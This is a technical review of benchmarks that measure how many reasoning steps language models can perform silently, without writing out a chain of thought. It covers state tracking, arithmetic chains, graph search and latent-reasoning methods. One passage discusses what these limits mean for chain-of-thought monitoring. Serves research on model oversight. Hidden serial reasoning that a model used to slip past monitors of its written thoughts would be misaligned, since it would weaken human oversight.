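*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) introduces StateBench, a dataset that separates the number of updates from the kind of update. Each item starts as a sequence of overwrites and swaps on 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, with from about ten to 64,000 assignments. A swap takes three assignments because a temporary variable has to hold one of the values.

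A program then rewrites the sequence at three easier levels. The table shows how it rewrites one swap when a starts at 8, b at 11 and the temporary variable at 81, with numbers wrapping around to 0 after 99. The names of the levels come from algebra.

| Level | What an assignment can do | The same three assignments | Final a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Repeat the starting value | temp = 81; a = 8; b = 11 | 8 and 11 |
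| Aperiodic | Overwrite with a new value | temp = 8; a = 11; b = 8 | 11 and 8 |
| Soluble | Overwrite, or add to the variable's own value | temp = temp + 27; a = a + 3; b = b + 97 | 11 and 8 |
| General finite | Overwrite, or copy another variable | temp = a; a = b; b = temp | 11 and 8 |

All four versions have the same number of variables and assignments, in the same places, so differences in number or position can't explain why a model succeeds on one version and fails on another. The versions are matched much more closely than in most tests of hop count, but not perfectly. Only the soluble version requires addition, so a model could fail it through poor arithmetic.

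StateBench also shows that the number of updates can be a misleading measure of serial depth. At the two lowest levels, no assignment depends on an earlier one, even in a sequence of 64,000. The longest dependency chain is about 21,300 steps at the soluble level and 32,100 at the general level. Even these figures are higher than the serial depth required, since a model can add many increments at once and merge swaps in pairs.

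Another measure, sensitivity, is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final result. It resembles the *REALHOP* audit of supporting documents. Sensitivity is typically 0.08 at the two lowest levels and about 0.75 at the two highest, so at the lower levels a model can ignore most of the sequence and still be right. In samples of real Python code, sensitivity was often either very high or very low, so tracking variables in ordinary programs sometimes involves the harder kind of update.

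### What models learn from StateBench

The first experiments trained models with 275 million parameters directly on StateBench, using sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. The models had to give the final values without writing any intermediate ones. Some were transformers, some used Gated DeltaNet, and some combined the two. Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design that carries a table of numbers forward, updating it at each token.

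The transformers learned the r-trivial and aperiodic levels at the lengths they were trained on, but none of them fully learned the general level, even at those lengths. Without position information, they got worse as soon as the sequences exceeded the training length. With a common method of encoding position, they got worse only beyond about ten times that length. The Gated DeltaNet models scored perfectly on the three lower levels at every length up to 64,000. They also learned the general level at the training lengths, and the more flexible of two versions kept working up to roughly ten times those lengths.

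The transformers did not necessarily run out of layers, because merging 256 updates in pairs takes only eight rounds. The amount of information may be a bigger problem. To merge two groups of swaps, the model has to represent where every value has moved, and 16 values can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways. A pointer in a simple lookup chain only has to identify one variable. Training may also fail to produce this parallel pairwise method even when the model has the capacity for it. Presenting the sequences in order of sensitivity, from low to high, made little difference.

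Recurrent models are well suited to these tasks because they can apply each update as they reach it, but ordinary pretraining doesn't necessarily teach them to follow links in a prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, both recurrent models and transformers failed the two-hop birth-year question, and combining the two designs didn't help.

The second set of experiments used pretrained models with no special training on the task. These included a transformer and a hybrid version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose among five possible final states. They did well at the r-trivial level, and the Olmo models reached about 90% at the aperiodic level. At the general level, every model scored no better than chance at every length.

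This failure is surprising for the shortest sequences, which have only around ten assignments and so no more than a few swaps, making lack of depth an unlikely cause. The models may never have learned to carry out swaps in a single pass, or the task may have confused them. The wording certainly affected results at the easier levels. StateBench presents each sequence in six ways, including computer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people moving between rooms. Models did much better on a version written in the style of RULER than on the same sequence written as changes to a spreadsheet. The reported scores use whichever wording suited the model best, so poor wording explains at most part of the failure at the general level.

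The paper also tests four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They had to produce the final values instead of choosing from a list. All four did well at the two lower levels, but at the soluble and general levels, accuracy fell to chance once the prompt reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The paper calls these reasoning models and doesn't report switching their reasoning off, so the results aren't no-CoT scores. They do show that long sequences of updates remain difficult even for models that can reason before they answer. Measuring hidden depth with StateBench would require repeating the test with reasoning off and using shorter sequences that pass the CoT control.

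### A perfect score at ten hops

Simple lookup chains have become too easy for at least one model. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered all 1,000 items in a set of chains of up to ten hops without using a chain of thought. GPT-5.5 got 63% right.

Astra made no errors in 1,000 attempts, so its true error rate on this mix of items is probably below 0.3%, though a perfect score can't show where the model's limit is. The estimate is less precise for the longest chains. If the items were spread evenly over one to ten hops, only 100 of them had ten, and an error rate of up to about 3% at that length would still be consistent with the result.

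The minimum serial depth is also lower than "ten hidden steps" suggests, because pointer doubling can cover ten links in four rounds. Nobody has shown which method Astra uses. Subramani put Astra's limit on trivia chains at roughly four or five hops. The two results could still reflect a similar serial depth, because a model can't look up several links of a trivia chain at once if it doesn't yet know which facts it needs.

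GPT-5.5's score of 63% is harder to interpret than Astra's 100%. GPT-5.5 might have followed six links reliably and failed on longer chains, or it might have made some mistakes at every length. The overall score fits both patterns, though they would mean very different things. The difference between the models is clear enough, but it may be larger than the measured 37 points because Astra couldn't score above 100%.

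The saturated test remains useful as a control. If Astra fails on a chain of trivia, the cause is unlikely to be a general inability to follow links without writing them down. The model more likely has trouble recalling the facts, or using them in the form in which it recalls them. The test can also rank weaker models and show whether a prompt or interface interferes with direct answers. If Astra's score fell to 80% after a change of instructions, the instructions would be the first thing to check.

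Making the chains longer is an inefficient way to find Astra's limit. Twenty hops would require only one more round of doubling than ten, and raising the number of rounds from four to eight would take more than 128 hops. A prompt with that many hops would contain so many assignments that a failure could easily come from a search error. Short sequences of swaps are more promising, because a model can't shorten them by counting or by looking up the last assignment. A model could still merge the swaps in pairs, so a designer would have to report the number of rounds as well as the number of swaps.

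## Chains of arithmetic

Each link in an arithmetic chain requires a calculation, while links in a lookup chain only copy a value. If a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, then c = 9. Because 9 doesn't appear in the prompt, a model can't find it just by matching names. A generator sets the nominal depth by choosing how many equations separate the given numbers from the variable in the question. If an equation can use two earlier variables, the chain becomes a graph.

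Many generators work modulo a small prime, often 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 17 + 13 becomes 7. Every value stays between 0 and 22, fits in one token, and is as easy to work with at the end of a long chain as at the start.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version. A program draws a random graph, names the variables at random, assigns numbers to the starting variables, and connects the rest by addition, subtraction or multiplication. The number of variables in a graph is a poor guide to its depth. The paper's example has nine variables, five of which need computing, but none is more than two equations away from the given numbers. A looped transformer trained on graphs of up to 32 variables also solved graphs several times larger.

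### Word problems with a hidden graph

Several later generators borrow from iGSM, which comes from a 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series, as does the birth-year test. iGSM imitates the school problems of GSM8K with sentences about, for example, the number of backpacks in each of a school's film studios. Its settings include op, the number of operations in the solution, and ip, the number of quantities in the problem, some of which may not be needed for the answer. The medium version has up to 20 quantities, with up to 15 operations in training and 23 in testing. The hard version has up to 28 quantities, with up to 21 operations in training and 32 in testing. The sentences always appear in random order.

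The operation count overstates the depth here too. In one seven-operation example, two operations only read a number from the text (p = 17 and W = 13). The other five form a chain, but only the last is a multiplication, so the whole problem reduces to:

answer = (p + W) × (12 + p + 3W), modulo 23

The first bracket is 30, which is 7 modulo 23, and the second is 68, which is 22. Their product is 154, or 16 modulo 23. Someone with this formula could work out both brackets at once and finish in three rounds.

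The iGSM models wrote out their solutions and solved 99% of problems like those in training, so that score measures externalized reasoning. But they evidently still had to work out silently what to calculate. Their solutions rarely included an unnecessary calculation, and a probe could identify the necessary quantities before the model wrote its first word. On harder questions, models sometimes calculated a quantity they didn't need, and in 51% to 83% of those cases the probe had wrongly marked it as necessary. A 16-layer model also solved longer problems than a 4-layer model twice its size.

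GSM8K has too few long problems to study, with only 26 in its test set that take exactly eight operations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Infinite*, therefore built a generator with no upper limit on problem length, and tested the strongest models on problems with more than 100 operations. Their distractors are quantities calculated from the real ones that the answer doesn't depend on, and they can fill a prompt to 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. A search program that easily found the relevant lines in RULER couldn't separate the relevant lines from these distractors. The generator also has a reverse mode, which might give the total number of animals in a zoo and ask for the number of monkeys. Unlike iGSM's shuffling, which reorders the sentences, this mode changes which value is missing.

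On the hardest set without distractors, accuracy first fell below 50% at 18 operations for GPT-4o, 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 100 for DeepSeek-R1. These models could write out their working, so the numbers don't measure how many operations the models can do without writing them out.

### Adding up without the intermediate values

In the chain a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, a model can replace each variable with its definition to get c = 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, then add the numbers in any order. For example, it can compute 4 − 3 = 1, 1 + 6 = 7 and 7 + 2 = 9 without computing that a is 8 or b is 5.

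If the middle equation becomes b = 3 − a, adding the numbers with their visible signs no longer works. It gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the right answer is 4 + 3 − (6 + 2) = −1, which is 22 modulo 23. The minus sign in front of a reverses the signs of both 6 and 2, but the equation that contains them doesn't show this.

A subtracted variable doesn't force a model to go step by step, however. Whether a number keeps its sign depends only on how many later equations subtract the variable carried forward from the previous step:

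final value = sum of (−1)^m × n over all the given numbers

Here n is a number with its visible sign and m is the number of later subtractions. If the last equation were c = 10 − b, 6 and 2 would change sign twice and 3 would change sign once, giving 6 + 2 − 3 + 10 = 15. A model could find all these counts in parallel, much as the LEGO models seem to have counted minus signs. Multiplying by fixed numbers wouldn't prevent this kind of shortcut, because any series of such steps reduces to one multiplication and one addition.

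Repeated terms allow an even simpler shortcut. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku was always right on sums of 5 to 300 identical terms because it multiplied the value by the number of terms. Counting additions would therefore overstate the number of steps it took, by hundreds for the longest sums.

### Ordered and shuffled equations

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to add up the visible numbers in this way. (They are a different team from the Lin, Chen and Xu of the identity-bridge experiment.) They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model from random weights on chains of one to five steps, modulo 23. After the first step, each equation combines a number and the previous variable by addition or subtraction. The model had to give the final value immediately. To prevent it from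 recalling partial results, Lin and colleagues removed test problems whose opening calculations matched those in the training data.

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model answered every problem of up to five steps correctly. It solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never seen problems that long. Subtracted variables made little difference.

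Two more experiments suggest that this model computed the intermediate values. In one, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations, either keeping or changing the second variable's value, and patched the resulting activations into the original run. When that value stayed the same, the effect of patching faded after the second step. In the other, they limited how far back each token could attend. The model failed completely when attention covered only the six tokens of the current equation, but recovered quickly once it also covered the end of the previous one.

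Even this model may not have tracked the variables. In ordered problems, the variable in each equation is always the result of the previous equation, so the model can ignore the variable names.

Shuffling the equations removes that regularity. Lin and colleagues trained another model on up to five orders of each problem. The table compares its accuracy on randomly ordered problems with the expected share of problems that have no subtracted variable. That share follows from the generator's settings, under which each step after the first subtracts the previous variable a quarter of the time.

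| Steps | Accuracy | Problems with no subtracted variable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 83% | 56% |
| 4 | 53% | 42% |
| 5 | 37% | 32% |
| 6 | 23% | 24% |

The accuracy column alone looks like a model running out of depth after three or four steps. But from four steps on, the model does only a little better than it would by solving the problems with no subtracted variable and failing the rest. Splitting the results by the number of subtracted variables shows this directly:

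| Subtracted variables | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | – | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | – | – | 2% |

Random guessing would get about 4%. The model did about equally well whether the equations appeared forwards, backwards or shuffled, as one would expect if it was adding up the visible numbers. Patching a larger, pretrained model gave similar evidence, because the variable's token affected the answer only when the variable was being subtracted.

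The title's general claim is too strong. With a pretrained 24-layer model and 500,000 five-step templates instead of 25,000, accuracy on shuffled problems rose to 81% with three subtracted variables and 44% with four. Adding up visible numbers can't produce those scores, so this model must have learned either to go step by step or to work out the signs. Five-step problems with four subtracted variables are also rare, at about 1 in 256, which may explain some of the remaining errors but not all of them, because the model trained on ordered equations had the same proportion in its training data and handled them well.

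### Large models without written steps

Lin and colleagues then gave three-step problems to four large models and scored only the replies without written working. The intermediate values stayed between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need modular arithmetic. This table shows a version in words, about people's numbers of apples:

| Model | Order | No subtracted variable | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
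| GPT-4o | Forward | 94% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | Shuffled | 88% | 39% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Forward | 98% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Shuffled | 85% | 64% | 20% |

GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. A test that reported only GPT-4o's accuracy by number of steps could therefore put the limit on how many steps it can handle almost anywhere, depending on how often the problem generator subtracts a variable.

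*Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Merin, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a right answer need not depend on a stored intermediate value. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step problems in which one equation gives b from two digits and another gives a from b. For problems that the model answered correctly without written steps, Merin took activations from a problem with a different b and used them to replace all the model's activations at the five positions between b's equation and the token before the answer. If the model had computed b and carried it forward, its answer should have changed to match the new b. The answer changed this way in at most 0.3% of cases, while replacing the activations at one of the original numbers changed the answer as predicted in 88% to 90%.

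Yet a probe could read b at the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy, so probing alone would have suggested that the model had computed it early. The model may still have worked out b at the moment of answering. The result also doesn't mean that the model never uses intermediate values, because in another test it went from a city to the capital of that city's country without writing down the country.

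Newer models can do silent arithmetic that adding up visible numbers can't explain. The arithmetic problems on which Greenblatt tested filler tokens, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, have five to seven operations on numbers from −99 to 99. One of them is:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The double slash means division rounded down. Because of this division and the multiplications, a model can't just add the numbers in any order, and five of the six operations depend on one another in sequence. Without filler or repeats, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.8%, GPT-5.2 25.0%, GPT-4o 15.0% and GPT-3.5 6.7%. These scores combine all lengths and mixes of operations, so many of the correct answers may come from easier expressions, and the scores don't establish the maximum number of steps a model can perform.

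Kurtulush reports silent accuracy by number of steps, though for an older open model, Qwen-2.5-32B. It correctly answered 53.8% of the 444 GSM8K problems with two or three calculations and 18.0% of the 294 with four to six. Because these groups are large, the drop is much firmer evidence than the score on the 14 longest problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, silent accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4% as the number of equations rose from one to seven or more, while accuracy with written working fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. The step counts for both datasets may include calculations or equations that do not depend on one another.

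### When models can write their working

Models are less accurate on longer procedures even when they can write down each result. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (*When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, 2026) gave 15 open models procedures of 5 to 95 steps, in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier values. On average, the models' first answers were correct 63% of the time with five steps and 20% of the time with 95.

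The prompt asked the models to show every step and intermediate value, and they had room for at least 32,768 tokens. But the prompt also told them to output only the final answer between tags. Given these conflicting instructions, some models wrote every step, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer very early with no visible steps. It had the highest average accuracy, at 60.0%.

That would be remarkable if it had executed dozens of steps silently, but the evidence can't show this without a check for hidden reasoning tokens. Some procedures also collapse. In the published example of gpt-oss-120b answering without steps, the inputs are x = 8 and y = 7, and the five steps are:

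S3 = x + y; S4 = S3 − y; S5 = S4 − y; S6 = S4 − y; S7 = y + S5

S4 equals x, S6 is never used, and S7 adds back the y that S5 subtracted, so the answer to this five-step procedure is x.

The fall from 63% to 20% doesn't measure reasoning depth either. The share of replies with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points over the same range, which could account for more than half of the drop. Many models also stopped before completing all the steps. Panda and colleagues didn't use a modulus, so some products reached 10^190, and accuracy was about 35 points lower for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction. Requiring models to use values from up to seven steps back lowered accuracy by a further 24 points. These are mostly problems with keeping accurate records over a long text.

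Accuracy on chains from the same generator thus reflects how much of the chain a model can compute or shorten in its activations if it must answer immediately, and how reliably it can continue a procedure if it may write out its steps. Kurtulush cites an early example from the GSM8K paper, in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when trained to write its steps and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

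A model can also write out only some of the steps. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on expressions with 10 or 20 operations, modulo 11. The training text contains the problem, the first L steps of the solution, and then the answer. With 20 operations and L = 15, the model writes 15 steps and has to do the last five silently. At L = 0 it does every step silently, and at L = 20 it writes them all. Varying L on the same problems would be a good way to find how many steps a model can do silently, provided those steps can't be shortened.

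### New numbers in familiar templates

Even when the numbers are new, a model may have learned the template, the pattern of operations that leads to the answer. For example, if many training problems require halving a price and then subtracting a gift, a model could learn "half the price minus the gift" as a single operation and solve these two-step problems in one step.

This limits what Kurtulush's test on GSM-Symbolic can show, because GSM-Symbolic keeps GSM8K's templates. The test makes it unlikely that recall of whole answers explains the gap between silent and written accuracy, but it doesn't show how many steps the model had learned to combine.

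iGSM deals with this by separating the templates themselves. A program strips each solution of its numbers and names, converts what is left into a code number, and uses that number to assign the template to either training or testing. No template appears in both. There are at least 7 billion templates for medium problems with 15 operations, and 90 trillion for hard problems with 21, far too many for a small model to store. As an independent check, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that the generator keeps the full calculation for every problem, so a program can check each line of a written solution as well as the answer.

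But knowing a template doesn't always help. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on each template with only one set of variable names, it often failed on the same templates with new names. Two sets were enough to fix this. A model trained on far more varied text would probably transfer what it knows more easily.

Outside researchers can't separate templates in this way for a commercial model. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the large models had trained on similar synthetic problems, which could have inflated the models' scores. As with chained trivia questions, keeping the test items private wouldn't rule out training on similar ones. A safer test would compare accuracy on combinations of operations that no public generator produces with accuracy on familiar patterns of the same serial depth.

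## Finding a path in a graph

In a lookup or arithmetic chain, each link leads to only one next step. A node in a graph can have several links, and a wrong choice may not become apparent until many steps later, so the model has to look ahead to choose the right first step.

### The star graph

A star graph has a central node, the source, and k branches of equal length running out from it. Each branch has m nodes besides the source, and the target is the last node of a randomly chosen branch. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, ask the model to name only the first node on the way from the source to the target. Here is a case with k = 3 and m = 3, where the source is 7 and the target is 8:

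```
7 - 2 - 9 - 4
7 - 5 - 1 - 8
7 - 3 - 6 - 0
```

The model receives the links in this drawing only as a shuffled list of pairs: 1 5, 9 4, 7 3, 2 7, 8 1, 6 0, 5 7, 3 6, 9 2.

The model could go from 7 to 2, 5 or 3, and nothing near 7 shows which is right, so it is easier to start from the target. The only pair containing 8 is "8 1". The other pair containing 1 is "1 5", and the other pair containing 5 is "5 7", which reaches the source, so the answer is 5. A forward search also works, but it has to follow all three branches at once or try them one after another.

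The branches have equal lengths so that 2, 5 and 3 look alike. Each appears in two pairs, one of them with the source, and each begins a branch with three nodes. The node numbers are random, so only its connection to the target distinguishes 5 from the other two. With k branches, a model that has learned only to name a neighbour of the source will be right one time in k, which is 50% with two branches and 10% with ten.

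Xu and colleagues leave out m = 2 because the answer is then the target's only neighbour, which a model can find in one lookup. By the same count, m = 3 takes two lookups, plus a third to confirm that the node is next to the source. A model that always sees graphs of one size could skip that check, so a reported depth of seven may require only six lookups in a row.

### Why next-token training failed

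In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in a form where the model writes the whole path. They trained models on 200,000 graphs of one size and tested them on new graphs of the same size. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large on branches of four nodes (m = 4 in Xu's notation) under four training methods.

| Branches | Guessing | Whole path | First node only | Path in reverse | Whole path, earlier nodes hidden |
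|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. Once it has the first node of the path, it can find each later node with one lookup, so it learns to predict those nodes quickly and without planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. When they gave the trained models a random neighbour of the source as the first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern during training, with models learning to predict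 the later nodes while their accuracy on the first stayed at chance.

The cheat can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed when they had to predict only the first node, where the cheat was unavailable. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this failure to an all-or-nothing training signal. A model that gets three of four lookups right still ends up at the wrong node, and its loss is no lower than if it had got none right. If there are C possible operations at each of l steps, training may have to search through C^l combinations for the one that works.

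The last column of the table shows how the other nodes can help. Here the model had to predict the whole path without seeing any of it, so it couldn't use the cheat. Finding the node next to the target takes one lookup, and a model that has learned to do this needs only one more lookup to find the node before it. GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also found that models learn to reason backwards on star graphs when they have to predict more than one token ahead.

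*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) replicates the chance-level result for graphs in the prompt, but reports that a model can find paths to ends it has not practised if it memorised one fixed star graph in its weights during training. With trivia, by contrast, models had more trouble using facts from memory than facts in the prompt. A model that has memorised a whole graph may have learned roughly where each node lies in it, and then the number of links in a path would be a poor measure of how many steps the model takes to find it.

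### Twenty steps from mixed practice

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) got a much more positive result in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* by changing the training data. Their graphs have one-way links and irregular shapes, and the model must again name the next node on a path to the goal. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones.

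Nearly all randomly drawn graphs need a lookahead of only one or two, and a model trained on them did badly at a lookahead of five. Saparov and colleagues therefore wrote a generator that produces every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often. It also adds extra links so that the model can't pick out the right node by counting connections. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer transformer was nearly perfect at every lookahead.

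By changing parts of the input and tracing the effects through the attention heads, Saparov and colleagues found that the model searches from all the nodes in parallel. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges that set with the set of a node at its edge. In the best case the sets double in size with every layer, so six layers can cover 20 steps. They couldn't if the model followed one link per layer, even working from both ends. The trained model often merged smaller sets than it could have, since it had more layers than it needed. This may be why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could manage 13 and 14 but nothing beyond.

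For eight-layer models, the proportion of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the models bigger didn't help, and letting them write out their search didn't solve the problem either. These were all small models trained from random weights, so we can't conclude much about what a pretrained model could learn.

### Three steps, five and seven

Xu and colleagues argue that the two earlier results don't conflict. Mixed training lets a model learn two steps first and then extend the method to three or more, much as a curriculum helped with chains of invented facts. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to learn the whole method at once. To test how far a model can get by learning it all at once, Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single size and gave it feedback only on the first node.

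Their skill score corrects for guessing:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model passes at depth m if, for at least one of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), the probability of scoring at least as well by guessing is at most 1 in 100,000. With 100 test graphs, a model needs 72 right answers to pass with two branches and 26 with ten.

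| Model | Training graphs per size | Greatest depth learned | Branch counts learned at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | 100,000 | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

Xu and colleagues say that the small transformer's success at three steps contradicts Bachmann and Nagarajan. But the shortest branches Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had m = 4, where Xu's small transformer also fails, so the two papers' results for small models agree. The small transformer still failed at four steps when given up to 32 layers, more heads or wider activations.

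During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which took them to chance level. After that, they either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs. Whether a model discovers the method therefore seems to vary from run to run. The last column of the table also suggests this, since GPT-4o learned the five-step task with three and five branches but not with four. Four branches should be no harder than five, so that run probably just failed to find the method. If so, repeated runs might raise some of these limits.

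The table isn't a clean comparison of model sizes, because the amount of training also differed greatly. GPT-4o had 100 examples per graph size, the small transformer had 100,000, and Saparov's had hundreds of millions. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might help GPT-4o but think it unlikely, because the failures are so abrupt and the open models also failed with more examples.

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting alone, with its reasoning effort set to "none". It passed at five steps with instructions only, and at seven when the prompt included three examples with answers but no intermediate steps.

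The figure of five is probably too low. At six steps without examples, GPT-5.4 missed the threshold at all five branch counts but beat chance at each. Overall, it got about 208 of the 500 graphs right, while guessing would get about 138, a gap too large to plausibly be luck. The test sets were too small for this advantage to meet the strict threshold. With examples, its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden failures in fine-tuning.

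### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Fine-tuned models could carry out searches that were too long for them to learn directly. No model trained on graphs with six, seven or eight steps did better than guessing. But Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, after training only on five-step graphs, beat chance at up to eight steps, though one passage of the paper implies nine for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is discovering the strategy, not executing it.

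Their chain-of-thought control supports this. When the training answers spelled out the backward path from the target, the Qwen models learned the task within about 20 training updates, even for graphs with 20 steps. Xu and colleagues then trained the small transformer on the written path and gradually removed steps from the front of it. On graphs with two branches, the transformer learned to solve six steps without writing any of them, twice the depth it had learned on its own. With three or more branches, it reached no greater depth than before.

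The fine-tuned models were also limited in execution. On graphs deeper than those in their training, many of their wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch (in the example above, 1 instead of 5). For Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned only three-step graphs, such answers made up 95% of its errors. It had probably learned to take a fixed number of steps back from the target, which leaves it one node short on a longer branch. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because the model scored below chance even though it searched in the right direction.

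Attention in the small transformer gives further evidence of a backward search. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the last token's attention to the list of links went to links on the correct path. Equal attention to all the links would give a proportion of 1/k for k branches. The proportion was almost exactly 1/k where the model had failed, and clearly higher where it had succeeded with three or more branches. With four and five branches, the lower layers attended to the target and higher layers to nodes progressively closer to the source. There was no such pattern with two branches, perhaps because the model can follow one branch forwards and choose the other if the first doesn't reach the target.

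Xu and colleagues think their results support chain-of-thought monitoring, because a model that can't discover deep plans silently would have to learn them from explicit teaching or write them out. Their argument depends on real training resembling theirs. But ordinary text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so it is closer to Saparov's mixed training than to graphs of one fixed depth. GPT-5.4 may have reached seven steps through such training, so its result doesn't show what it could discover from answers alone.

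### Fewer rounds than links

Pointer doubling would lower the serial depth of this task too, because the model can join neighbouring links before it reads which node is the target. A 20-step search would then take five rounds. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that such parallel solutions exist, and Saparov's model learned one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that when a model writes out its search one move at a time, each layer beyond the second doubles the distance it can check before a move.

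It isn't clear whether the models in *The Depth Ceiling* join links in rounds like this. The attention measurements can't rule it out, because they cover only the last token and the joining would happen at the positions of the links. GPT-4o's extension from five steps to eight happens to match the range that three rounds would cover. But its accuracy fell steadily over those steps, whereas a model that always ran three rounds should do equally well up to eight and then fail. Qwen2.5-7B's errors also look more like step-by-step search. For GPT-5.4, "seven latent steps" could mean anywhere from three to seven rounds.

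Nobody seems to have published star-graph scores for GPT-6 Astra. Searching back from the target is a lookup chain, and Astra made no mistakes on lookup chains of up to ten hops, so it could probably find paths of more than seven hops.

### Coconut and ProsQA

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, used a graph task to test a model that reasons in vectors. Their method, Coconut (for "chain of continuous thought"), feeds the activation at the end of a forward pass back to the model as its next input, instead of a word. Each such vector requires another forward pass, so Coconut's scores don't measure what a model can do in one pass.

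The model first trains on examples with written reasoning. In later stages, vectors replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain.

In ProsQA, the graph task, the links are sentences about invented categories. In one item, the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, so the answer is "lempus". About twenty other sentences describe side branches, some of which lead from other people to "scrompus".

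To build an item, a program adds nodes one at a time and links each to a few earlier ones, favouring those far from the starting points. It prevents many nodes from descending from both the named person and a second starting node, so that the graph contains two separate groups of descendants of similar size. The right answer comes from the named person's group and the wrong one from the other. On average, a graph has 23 nodes and 36 links, and the shortest path to the answer has 3.8 links.

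Guessing between the two options would be right half the time. The table shows results for GPT-2, with GSM8K's school problems for comparison.

| Training | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Coconut | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Coconut without the stages | 76.1% | 14.4% |
| Same stages, fixed pause tokens instead of vectors | 96.6% | 24.1% |
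| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |

Hao and colleagues credit Coconut's success to a breadth-first search, which explores all branches together, one level at a time. They interrupted the model after one or two vectors and made it continue in words. In one example, after the first vector, the model spread its probability over several categories directly linked to the person, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After the second, it put 0.87 on "rorpus", which lies on a different branch from "lempus". *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) explained in theory how one vector could hold many nodes at once, and found that the vectors were more similar to reachable nodes than to unreachable ones.

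But the last row of the table undermines this explanation for ProsQA. A model that went through the same stages without any vectors scored 95.5%, so staged training accounts for about 19 of the 20 points that Coconut gained over training on answers alone. Hao and colleagues note that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on this task.

### Does Coconut search?

Later experiments altered the vectors after training. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) and *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) deleted them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) added noise to them.

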